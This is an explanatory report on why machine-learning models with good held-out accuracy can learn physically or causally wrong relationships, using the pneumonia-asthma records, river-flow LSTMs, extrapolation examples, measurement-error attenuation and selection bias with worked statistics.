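# How accurate models learn physically wrong relationships from sparse and biased data

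## What does it mean for an accurate model to have learned a physically wrong relationship?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to recorded cases to predict an outcome in new ones, such as whether a patient will die, how much water a river will carry, or how warm a room will get. Developers usually judge a model by how closely its predictions match outcomes that were not used in the fitting. A model can do well by that measure and still contain a relationship that contradicts the process behind the data. Its predicted risk may fall when a patient has a dangerous condition, or its predicted room temperature may stay the same when the heating goes up. Two defects in the data commonly lead to this. One is a *sparse region*, a range of the measurements with very few cases. The other is *sampling bias*, a systematic difference between the cases in the data and the cases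 the model will be used on.

One set of hospital records appears to contain an example of each. It covers 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions used these records to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). An additive model computes a separate score for each measurement and adds the scores, so a person can plot each score as a curve and inspect it.

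In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) later reviewed an additive model of the same records with a physician. The model's AUC, a measure of accuracy explained below, was 0.853. An earlier version of their work, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest, two popular methods that combine many decision trees. The additive model was therefore about as accurate as these two, but it predicted a lower risk of death for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger, and a lower risk for patients with asthma than for patients without it.

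Patients over 100 are rare. Of the 5,000 patients whom Wang and colleagues loaded to check the model, 28 were in the affected age range. (The 2021 version calls the 5,000 test cases, and the 2022 version calls them training cases. The second description fits the numbers, since the 30% of patients set aside for testing come to only about 4,260.) The XGBoost and random forest models also have the drop, but it is harder to find there because nobody can read those models one curve at a time.

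For asthma, by contrast, more patients of the same kind would not have helped. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation, but the pattern itself is not in doubt. In the 1990s a rule-learning program found it first, as an explicit rule that asthma means lower risk, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the measurements, found it too. The project's neural networks were more accurate than either. The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, but they would not try the networks on patients because they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned.

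That worry looks justified in hindsight. The 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive treatment explained these patterns too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana named heart disease along with chest pain and wrote that he believed the old neural network had learned both patterns without anyone noticing.

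### Inputs, scores and the learned response

A model's *inputs* are the measurements that go into it. The pneumonia records have 46, including age, heart rate and whether the patient has asthma. The computer fits the model to cases called the *training data*. The developers keep back other cases from the same collection, called the *held-out data*, and the model's accuracy on them is the *held-out score*. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and held out 4,352.

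Three scores recur in this subject. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no outcomes. For a model that predicts death, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 0.853 means the model ranks about 85 of 100 such pairs correctly. R-squared applies to predicted quantities. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Hydrologists call this formula Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency when they apply it to observed and simulated river flow.

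All three scores compare predictions with recorded outcomes. None of them involves changing an input to find out what the prediction does, and that is the quantity of interest here. Write f for the model, x_j for one input and "rest" for all the others. The *learned response* to a change of size d in that input is

f(x_j + d, rest) − f(x_j, rest).

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) bases its definition of intelligibility on much the same idea, that people understand a model to the degree that they can predict how changing one input will change its output.

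For an additive model the subtraction is easy. The pneumonia model adds its scores on the scale of log odds, where the odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

When one input changes and the others stay fixed, every other term cancels, so the response is f_j(x_j + d) − f_j(x_j) for every patient. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, and those do not cancel. In the model that Wang and colleagues describe, asthma has a score of −0.2, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^−0.2, or about 0.82. For a patient at the average risk of 10.86%, this lowers the predicted risk to about 9.1%.

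A *physically inconsistent relationship* is a learned response that contradicts a law or a well-established mechanism, in its sign, its size or its respect for conservation. The word "physically" is a little generous to the pneumonia case, where the mechanism is physiological and the evidence for it is weaker than for a law of physics. There are four ways to get a response wrong:

- *Reversed sign.* The prediction moves in the opposite direction to the mechanism, as when asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.
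- *No response.* The prediction stays flat although the input matters, as in Caruana and colleagues' curve for heart rate, which hardly distinguishes a rate of 40 beats a minute from one of 120.
- *Wrong size.* The direction is right and the amount is not credible: in Wang and colleagues' model the predicted likelihood of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87.
- *Broken conservation law.* The predictions create or destroy something that nature conserves, as when a river model sends more water out of a valley over several decades than rain, snow and stored water can supply.

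The heart-rate curve is flat because of how the data was recorded. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate is zero, which means that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because everyone in that range counted as normal. The model therefore had no data for that part of the curve, and they say they do not know what risk it should predict there.

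Conservation is harder to check from a single curve because it involves several quantities at once. If a river basin receives an extra amount d of rain, the changes in river flow, evaporation, water stored in the ground and any flow to neighbouring basins must sum to d. We can check this sum directly when a model predicts all of these quantities, but when it predicts only river flow, its response to rain may look reasonable even if no possible change in evaporation could balance it.

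### Overfitting, shortcuts and plain error

The asthma pattern is not a case of overfitting. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), Lasko, Strobl and Stead define an overfit model as one that performs well on its training data but poorly on test data from the same distribution, because it relies on patterns that are in the training data only by chance. Asthmatics in the held-out data also went to intensive care, so a model that predicts lower risk for them gains accuracy there too. Very different learning methods all found the pattern, including a logistic regression, which has little capacity to memorise chance patterns.

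Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop in predicted risk after age 100 is mild overfitting, because their data contain very few patients aged 95 or more and the uncertainty around the curve is wide enough for risk to be constant from 90 to 106. If they are right, the overfitting is limited to a small part of the data and would be hard to see by comparing overall training and test scores. A physically inconsistent relationship can therefore overlap with overfitting, but it is a property of the model's response, which can be wrong with or without the gap between training and test scores that defines overfitting.

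Shortcut learning is a more closely related problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real-world use. A common example is a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from the metal tokens that hospitals place in the picture. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites this case and traces such correlations to selection bias, limited data and random sampling noise, which are much the same sources as those in this report.

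The difference is whether the input affects the outcome. A metal token has no effect on a patient's lungs, so the model should ignore it. Asthma and age do affect the outcome, so the model should use them, but it has learned the wrong direction or size for their effects. The asthma pattern can also hold when the model moves to a new hospital. If that hospital also sends asthmatics straight to intensive care, the model will keep predicting their risk of death accurately as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets a bed.

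Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating, because a learning algorithm cannot distinguish a pattern of disease from a pattern of hospital routine and uses whatever improves the prediction. Radiologists do something similar when they ask who ordered a scan and why. This is a fair reason not to blame the algorithm, but it does not make the model's response to asthma any safer to act on.

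Inaccuracy is the easiest fault to distinguish from a wrong learned relationship. A model that overestimates every patient's risk by exactly two percentage points, but is otherwise perfect, still has correct learned responses, because the constant error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. The pneumonia model, by contrast, predicts well, but some of its learned responses are wrong.

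### Right about the records, wrong about the decision

Asthmatics in the records did have a lower risk of dying, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that they can safely be sent home. Lasko and colleagues explain that the records could be used to estimate how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, while the project needed to know how likely the patient is to survive if sent home. The original researchers explicitly assumed that the two likelihoods would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital. This assumption fails for asthmatics, because their low risk in hospital seems to result from the care they would lose by going home.

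The formula for the learned response hides this. It holds the rest of the inputs fixed, but intensive care is not among the 46 inputs. When the asthma input changes from no to yes, the prediction changes by the combined effect of the disease and of the treatment that usually came with it. Weld makes the general point that a missing input can distort the response to any other input that correlates with it, and suggests that a record of whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient would probably have turned the sign for asthma around. Without some such record, Weld expects the model to fail badly on an asthmatic who has had no treatment, however high its test accuracy. (The general theory of how selection distorts a relationship comes later.)

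Lasko and colleagues think accounts of what went wrong with the pneumonia model have been muddled for years. In their view, the core problem was using a sound model for a question it did not answer, and changing the asthma weight by hand, as Caruana and colleagues proposed, fixes only a symptom. Caruana came to a rather similar position in a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he argued that a model's correctness depends on its use. The pneumonia model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how many asthmatics will die under existing care, because it predicts that well, but the same model needs repair before it guides treatment. A learned response counts as wrong relative to a claim about what happens when the input, or the care that follows from it, changes, so someone who makes no such claim can leave the response alone.

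### What justifies calling a response wrong

A learned relationship is most clearly wrong when it violates a conservation law. If a model's water or energy does not add up, no further data could show the model to be right, provided that the accounting includes every flow in and out. An unmeasured leak into deep groundwater, for example, can make a correct river model appear to violate conservation of mass.

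An expert's expectation is much weaker, and both pneumonia examples rest largely on one. There is good general evidence for the expectation about age. *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients*, an analysis of a nationwide hospital quality programme, found that mortality rose with age above 40. But the trend might change at the oldest ages, and several people have suggested why. Caruana and colleagues, who favour overfitting as the explanation for the drop, mention a rare class of people with genes that help them survive into old age. Weld wonders whether patients who reach 100 get more aggressive treatment. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*, a study of 9,718 people in Hong Kong, found that pneumonia caused 46.9% of deaths, more than any other cause, but this does not show how often centenarians who catch pneumonia die of it.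 The physicians who worked with Wang and colleagues wanted the drop removed for fear of denying care to old people who needed it, though they did not claim to know that the drop was false.

In the asthma example, the expectation itself is open to dispute. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* reports that among women with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, those who also had asthma were less likely to die in hospital after pneumonia. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other known factors. A meta-analysis of Spanish COVID-19 patients, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, found that the odds of death for asthmatics were 0.78 times those of other patients (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.88). These patients were under usual care, so the figures, like the older pneumonia records, cannot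 show that an untreated asthmatic is safe. They do show that the pattern also appears outside that older dataset.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had 0.57 times the odds of dying in intensive care compared with those without asthma. Patients in an acute asthma attack had 4.01 times the odds, with a wide interval of 1.35 to 11.97. A yes-or-no input for asthma combines these two groups, so it may not have a single correct sign, even in a model whose inputs include every treatment.

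Physicians' beliefs about asthma and pneumonia may well be right for the decision the 1990s project was meant to inform, which was whether to send a patient home. Testing them directly would mean withholding hospital care from some asthmatics at random, and Caruana and colleagues note that such experiments are usually unethical.

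## How does a shortage of data in one region produce a wrong relationship?

The pneumonia model's predicted risk drops after age 100, where the data include very few patients. Such a shortage can produce a wrong relationship in two ways. If the model closely fits the few cases available, chance differences between them can make the curve slope the wrong way. If there are no cases, or the model is too inflexible to fit them, its prediction depends on its formula and on cases from other regions, which may not match the physical process in this one.

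### How little of the input space the data cover

Even a long record leaves out most combinations of inputs. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physics tests for river models, illustrates this with a river basin. Rain, temperature and evaporative demand drive the basin, which stores water as soil moisture, snow and groundwater. Dividing each of these six quantities into ten bins gives a million possible regimes. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of those regimes. With only four quantities there would be 10,000 regimes, and the same record could in principle cover them all.

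Real coverage is lower than 1.5% because dry summer days are much alike. But many of the million regimes cannot occur, such as deep snow in a heatwave, and a model does not need data in every regime if the relationship changes smoothly between them.

Smoothness helps less as the number of inputs grows. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that approximate a curve with straight pieces. With d inputs, such a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces to keep the error below ε. Halving the error therefore takes about 1.4 times as many pieces with one input and 8 times as many with six, and the network has to learn where to place them from data.

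Checking each input separately can miss a shortage of data, because a record may contain many cold days and many days of heavy rain but no cold days with heavy rain.

### The chance of a reversed sign

Suppose that the outcome really does rise with an input, by b per unit, and that each recorded outcome also contains random noise with standard deviation σ:

y_i = a + b·x_i + e_i.

The least-squares slope through n cases is

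b̂ = Σ(x_i − x̄)·y_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)² = b + Σ(x_i − x̄)·e_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)².

The last term is the error in the slope. Its denominator equals n·s_x², where s_x is the standard deviation of the input among these n cases. If the noise is normal and independent from case to case, the error is normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ/(s_x√n), the slope's standard error. (Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives a more general variance that reduces to the square of this when the inputs contain no noise.) The fitted slope has the wrong sign when the error is more negative than −b, which happens with probability

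P(wrong sign) = Φ(−b·s_x·√n / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The ratio b·s_x/σ is the effect of a typical change in the input divided by the noise. If the ratio is a modest 0.3, the chance of a reversed sign is Φ(−0.6), or 27%, with four cases, about 7% with 25 cases, and 0.1% with 100.

The spread of the cases matters as much as their number. If 100 cases have only a fifth of the original spread, the ratio falls to 0.06 and the chance of a reversed sign is again 27%. A flexible model can also get the sign wrong in many places. If it fits separate slopes to ten stretches of data with 25 cases each, and every stretch has the same modest effect, the chance that at least one slope has the wrong sign is about 50%.

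A single straight line fitted to the whole dataset largely avoids this problem, because the thousands of cases elsewhere determine its slope. But the line is right in the sparse region only if the relationship there is the same as in the rest of the data.

### What different models predict in a gap

Take the curve y = x², with plenty of exact records for x between −3 and 3 and none beyond. The true value at x = 6 is 36. Four common kinds of model would fit the recorded part closely and then continue in different ways:

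| Model | Prediction at x = 6 | Learned response beyond x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | just under 9 | none |
| ReLU network | about 27 | right sign, too small |
| Gaussian process | heading back to 3 | reversed sign |
| Network with bounded units | levelling off at around 20 | right sign at first, then none |

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the tree gives the same prediction however far x moves beyond the data. Random forests average many trees and boosted models add them up, so their predictions are also constant beyond the data.

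Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero below a threshold and follows a straight line above it, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces, the last of which continues indefinitely. The true slope at x = 3 is 6, so Rocha and colleagues expect the network to continue roughly along 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, under idealised training. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions there.

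A network of smooth units can also make large errors. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, is flat on one side and close to a straight line on the other. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of GELU units on x² and found that its output kept growing in both directions, because some units rise to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

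A Gaussian process predicts a weighted combination of what it has seen, with weights that depend on distance:

prediction(x) = m + Σ α_i·k(x, x_i).

Here m is the prior mean, the value the model predicts before it has any data, and the α_i are coefficients set by fitting. A usual choice for k is exp(−(x − x_i)²/2ℓ²), which is close to zero when x is several length scales ℓ from every record, so the prediction there is close to m. People often set m to the average training outcome, which is 3 if the records are evenly spaced. The prediction will therefore fall from 9 towards 3 while the true curve climbs to 36. How soon the prediction starts to fall depends on ℓ, and a different k, such as one that includes a linear trend, can prevent the fall.

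Bounded units, such as sigmoids, approach a fixed value at each end. The predictions of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the last recorded value of 9. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry internal numbers forward, often have the same limit. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual recurrent model for river flow, each of these numbers h_i lies between −1 and 1, so a final prediction of the form c + Σ w_i·h_i can never exceed c + Σ|w_i|.

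In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated this ceiling for LSTMs they had trained on 196 Swiss river basins. It was 73 mm of river flow a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. In extreme rain, the network's predictions level off below this ceiling, because the internal gates that control how much of each day's rain enters its memory can block most of a one-day storm.

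Some networks drift towards an average instead. Rocha and colleagues discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues that, as cases become less familiar, the predictions of networks with many inputs tend to move towards the constant that would have given the lowest average training error. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to limits on how large the values in the networks' outputs and internal layers can grow. They consider the drift more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

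Now suppose that a few records resume at x = 6, so the gap has data on both sides. A tree typically splits halfway, at 4.5, and predicts about 9 below that point and about 36 above it. Its prediction stays constant across the gap except for a large jump at one arbitrary point. A ReLU network that draws one straight line across the gap predicts 22.5 at the midpoint, where the true value is 20.25. This error is at most h²·max|f″|/8, where h is the width of the gap and f″ measures how sharply the true curve bends, so a gap twice as wide can give four times the error. A Gaussian process with a short length scale moves back towards its prior mean in the middle of the gap, so its prediction may fall before it rises. A network with bounded units would probably do best here, because it can join the two sides smoothly as long as its maximum output is above 36.

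### How the dense region sets the shape of the sparse one

In the x² example, the records nearest the edge of the training range determine the slope of the straight line beyond it. Rocha and colleagues measured their GELU network's slopes far outside the range and found +5.50 on one side and −5.93 on the other, close to the true slopes of +6 and −6 at the edges.

This can reverse a sign even when the data contain no noise. Suppose the true curve is (x − 4)² and the records again stop at x = 3, just before the curve turns upward at x = 4. The slope at x = 3 is −2, so a network that continues in a straight line predicts 1 − 2(6 − 3) = −5 at x = 6. The true value there is 4 and rising. If the outcome cannot be negative, as with an amount of water, the prediction is also impossible.

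A few cases in the sparse region may not be enough to correct the shape. Suppose that a single parameter sets the slope in both regions, that cases in the dense region favour a slope of +1 and cases in the sparse region favour −1, and that every case pulls equally hard. If 99% of the cases are in the dense region, the squared error is smallest at

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98,

which has the wrong sign for the sparse region. (In an ordinary straight-line fit, cases far from the average pull harder than this, so a few extreme ones can count for more than their number.) More flexible models can give the sparse region its own parameters, but then only a few cases determine them, and the chance of a reversed sign from noise returns.

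Something similar may have happened in the Swiss river model. Only 66 days, about 0.01% of the training data, had flows above the network's ceiling of 73 mm. Baste and colleagues suggest that extreme floods may need different weights, because water then runs over the surface instead of through the soil, and that fitting those floods could have made predictions worse on ordinary days. The network's design allowed a higher ceiling, since training could have produced larger weights.

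Missing combinations of inputs cause errors even when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same idealised training, a ReLU network recovers a linear relationship everywhere if it has enough data extending in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in the training data, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the training range became much larger.

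If two inputs are equal in every record (x₁ = x₂) and the outcome equals x₁, then the formulas x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ all fit perfectly. Yet the second does not depend on x₁, and the third decreases as x₂ increases when x₁ is held fixed. Choosing between the formulas from the data requires records in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

### Noisy inputs as a rival explanation

Predictions that are too low at the top and too high at the bottom look like the result of having too few extreme cases. They can have another cause. Suppose that the true relationship is y = b·x, but that the data contain x plus a random measurement error with standard deviation u. The errors spread the points out horizontally and leave their heights unchanged, so a line through them is too shallow. With enough data the fitted slope settles at

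Cov(x + error, y) / Var(x + error) = b·s_x² / (s_x² + u²) = b / (1 + (u/s_x)²),

where s_x is now the spread of the true inputs. Statisticians call this attenuation. The slope is 1% too small when the true spread is ten times the measurement error, 10% too small when it is three times, and half its proper size when the two are equal. The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so more data of the same quality would not help. Noise in the outcomes does not cause attenuation either, although it makes the slope less certain.

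Neural networks have the same weakness. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), a network with two layers of 64 units was trained on 1,000 cases of y = 2x with noisy inputs. The compression closely followed the formula. Predictions covered about 90% of the true range when the spread of the true inputs was three times the noise, and about half when the two were equal. Ting spread the true inputs evenly, so a lack of extreme cases could not be the cause. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made no difference.

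The effect is larger for curved relationships. Ting estimates a loss of about 4% for a squared term and 8% for a cubed one when the spread of the input is ten times the noise. Several inputs that carry the same information can reduce the overall compression, because their errors partly cancel.

In a linear model with a single input, attenuation shrinks the fitted slope but cannot reverse its sign. When inputs are correlated, the sign can reverse. For example, two inputs might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 and true slopes of +1 and −0.1. If both are measured with independent errors of variance 0.25, Ting's formula for several inputs gives fitted slopes of about +0.55 and +0.24. The second slope has the wrong sign because the fit attributes some of the first input's effect to the second, and no number of additional cases would correct it.

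As with the asthma pattern, the wrong response scores better on held-out data than the correct one, because the shallow slope gives the best linear prediction from measurements that are as noisy as the training data.

A related explanation applies to hydrological models that underestimate floods. Rain gauges are often far apart, so modellers estimate the rain between them by interpolation, which smooths away the heaviest downpours. Bárdossy and Anwar (2023), in *Why do our rainfall–runoff models keep underestimating the peak flows?*, tested this on basins in south-west Germany. They treated a detailed reconstruction of 25 years of rain as the truth, sampled it at between 25 and 150 points, and fed the interpolated rain into two river models. In one model the largest flood shrank by almost half, and the underestimation mostly disappeared as gauges were added. Random errors of 10% in the gauge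 readings had little effect.

Both of their models used equations for the movement of water instead of learning everything from data, so the result does not show how large the effect would be in an LSTM. It does show that a model can underestimate flood peaks without any fault in how a network extrapolates. The problem here is too few gauges, so another 40 years of data from the same ones would not remove the smoothing.

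### Telling scarce data from noisy inputs

The most direct way to check whether scarcity is the cause is to change the number of cases in the sparse region while keeping the quality of the measurements the same. If it is, the model's response should move towards the expected one as cases are added, and models trained on separate random samples should differ less. Attenuation from measurement error would not change. When new cases are not available, developers can remove some existing ones and see whether the response gets worse, although this cannot show what would happen at values that nobody has recorded.

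The opposite check is to keep the same cases and change the measurements. Better instruments or repeated readings should steepen a response that noise has flattened. Deliberately adding noise is easier and should flatten the response further, by roughly the amount in the formula if the relationship is close to linear. Ting also offers a correction that estimates the true inputs together with the network's weights. To use it, the size of the errors in both inputs and outcomes must be known, and it works best when the input errors are less than about half the spread of the true values. If this correction removes a large part of the flattening, noise probably caused that part.

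Where the errors occur is a weaker clue to their cause. In *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, Askanazi and Grinberg (2023) measured how sparse the training data were around each test case. Prediction errors grew with sparsity in 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset on forest fires, where they suspect that the inputs contain too little information. Large errors in a well-covered region suggest poor inputs or a model that is too rigid. But extreme cases are usually both the rarest and the ones that attenuation shifts most, so large errors there could come from either sparse data or attenuation.

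The slope of a plot of predicted against recorded outcomes can also mislead. In Ting's simulations it measures attenuation because the true outcomes are known. With real records, when the model is a least-squares line, the slope of the plot equals R-squared on the training data, so any unexplained variation in the outcomes brings it below 1 even if the inputs are perfect.

For the Swiss river model, Baste and colleagues name rare floods, the squared-error criterion and noisy data as possible causes, and say that their experiments cannot separate them. Adding American basins to the training data of a larger network, with 256 internal states, raised the highest flow it would predict from 75 to 110 mm a day. The extra floods could explain this increase, but so could the wider range of conditions in the combined data, because a wider range also reduces attenuation. A cleaner test of scarcity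 would add more Swiss floods of the same sizes, with rain measurements of the same quality.

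## How can biased sampling reverse a relationship when data are plentiful?

Collecting more cases fixes a shortage of data but not a bias in how cases are selected, because the new cases are selected the same way. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) separates the two problems by assuming an infinitely large selected group, which removes chance error and leaves only the effect of selection. That effect can reverse the sign of a relationship.

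### Three averages to keep apart

Let Y be the outcome and x a set of values for the inputs.

- The *population average*, E[Y | x], is the average outcome of all cases with inputs x among those the model will face.
- The *recorded average*, E[Y | x, selected], is the average outcome of the cases with inputs x that entered the data.
- The *intervention average*, E[Y | do(x)], is the average outcome if someone set the inputs to x, whatever they would otherwise have been.

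With enough data and flexibility, a model that minimises squared error approaches the average outcome among recorded cases with the same inputs. Forecasting new cases requires that average for the whole population, while planning to change an input requires the average outcome after the change. These last two averages can differ even when sampling is unbiased. For example, storms follow low barometer readings, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm.

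### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

Bayes' rule connects the recorded outcomes to those in the population:

P(y | x, selected) = P(y | x) · P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x).

If a case's chance of entering the data depends only on its inputs, the two selection terms are equal and cancel. The recorded average then equals the population average wherever there are records. A hospital that keeps records only for patients under 60 can estimate the risk at age 45 correctly. It has no data at age 80, so a model must extrapolate there, as it would in a sparse region.

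If the chance of selection also depends on the outcome, the terms do not cancel, and some outcomes are over-represented among cases with the same inputs. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) states that selected data are enough to recover the relationship if selection is independent of Y among cases with the same X. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), this condition is also necessary unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions about the form of the relationship.

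Data from outside the sample can sometimes help correct selection bias. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) defines recoverability in a way that lets the analyst combine selected data with unbiased data on some of the variables. For example, selection might depend only on the inputs and on income, which affects the outcome and is recorded in the dataset. For people with inputs x, the analyst can use the selected cases to estimate the average outcome at each income, then weight each average by the share of those people who have that income in a census.

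Selection on an unrecorded cause of the outcome does the same kind of damage as selection on the outcome itself. Suppose that half the cases at x have some unrecorded factor. The probability of the outcome is p₀ without the factor and p₁ with it, and the chance of selection is s₀ without it and s₁ with it. A derivation in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) then gives

population average − recorded average = (p₀ − p₁)(s₁ − s₀) / (2(s₀ + s₁)).

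Suppose a factor divides the population into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 20%, and their chances of being selected are 30% and 90%. The population average is 15%, but the recorded average is 17.5%. This bias is zero if the factor has no effect on the outcome or no effect on selection. A bias that is the same at every x doesn't change the learned slope, so the bias can reverse the slope only if it varies with x.

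Datasets with roughly equal numbers of sick and healthy patients are a common and fairly mild form of biased sampling. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 357 malignant and 322 benign lung nodules, on which a network was right about 75% of the time. If only one nodule in a hundred is malignant among the patients being tested, the network's predicted risks are far too high. A nodule with a predicted risk of 50% would have a true risk of about 0.9%.

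When selection depends only on a yes-or-no outcome, it adds the same constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the two selection rates, to the log odds at every x. The predicted risks are wrong, but a sufficiently flexible model still gets the direction of every response right. Le Folgoc and colleagues warn that a model trained this way is also likely to learn wrong associations between inputs and outcome, but that seems too pessimistic about the signs of those associations.

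### How a positive slope becomes negative

The sign is in more danger when selection depends on the input and the outcome together. Suppose that

Y = 0.3X + e,

where X and e are independent and standard normal, and that the data contain only cases in which X + Y is above 0. A clinic might produce such data if it admits patients whose two symptom scores add up to enough. Researchers call a common effect of two variables a *collider*, because two arrows meet there in a diagram of causes. As *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) explains, selecting cases by the value of a collider typically creates a correlation between its causes. Here, a case with a low X gets in only if its Y is high, so low values of X go with high values of Y.

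To find the slope among the kept cases, write T for X + Y, which equals 1.3X + e. Then

Var(T) = 1.3² + 1 = 2.69,
Cov(X, T) = 1.3,
Cov(Y, T) = 0.3 × 1.3 + 1 = 1.39.

T is normal with mean zero, and keeping only its upper half removes a fraction 2/π, or about 0.637, of its variance. X and Y each consist of a part proportional to T and a part independent of T. Selection shrinks the variation in the proportional parts and does nothing to the independent ones, so

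Cov(X, Y | kept) = 0.3 − 0.637 × 1.3 × 1.39 / 2.69 = −0.128,
Var(X | kept) = 1 − 0.637 × 1.3² / 2.69 = 0.600.

The least-squares slope is the first divided by the second, about −0.21. A million cases would give this wrong answer more precisely than a thousand. Other filters on the same population give different slopes:

| Cases kept | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.30 |
| X above 0 | 0.30 |
| Y above 0 | 0.12 |
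| X + Y above 0 | −0.21 |
| Highest fifth of X + Y | −0.44 |

Selecting on X alone leaves the slope unchanged but makes its estimate less certain. Selecting on Y alone makes the estimated slope too small but cannot reverse it in this example. Keeping only points where X + Y is above 0 would reverse any true slope between 0 and about 0.53, so a positive relationship must be fairly strong to keep its sign.

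A flexible model would learn a curve instead of a line. At a given x, a case is kept only if e is above −1.3x, so the recorded average is

0.3x + φ(1.3x) / Φ(1.3x),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a value. This comes to 1.47 at x = −1, 0.80 at x = 0, 0.49 at x = 1 and 0.61 at x = 2. The curve falls until x is about 1.1 and then rises. About 10% of cases pass the filter at x = −1, and 90% pass at x = 1, so there is little selection left to distort the upper end. A developer who checked the model only at high values of x would find a response with the right sign.

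Randomising X before selection would not help. X is already independent of e in this example, as it would be under random assignment, so the population and intervention averages are both 0.3x, yet the fitted slope is still −0.21. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, write that randomised experiments cannot remove selection bias and that researchers can rarely detect it. Randomising after selection is better because it gives a fair comparison within the selected group. But that group may respond differently from everyone else, which is why *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) counts even these trials as not fully free of the bias.

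### An unrecorded treatment

A relationship can also reverse when the data include every case. The invented figures below follow the pattern that probably produced the asthma result in the pneumonia records. In this example, intensive care cuts every patient's risk of death by two thirds, and doctors give it to most patients with asthma but few of the others.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
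| Risk without intensive care | 15% | 10% |
| Risk with intensive care | 5% | 3.3% |
| Share who receive it | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded risk | 6.0% | 8.7% |

The recorded risk of death is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6.0% with asthma and 0.2 × 3.3% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.7% without it. Asthma raises the risk by half at either level of care, yet patients with asthma die less often. With the other figures unchanged, the recorded relationship reverses when more than 63% of patients with asthma receive intensive care.

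This is confounding by an unrecorded action, the intensive care. As with selection, something missing from the records distorts the response, but here no patients are missing, so the recorded average equals the population average.

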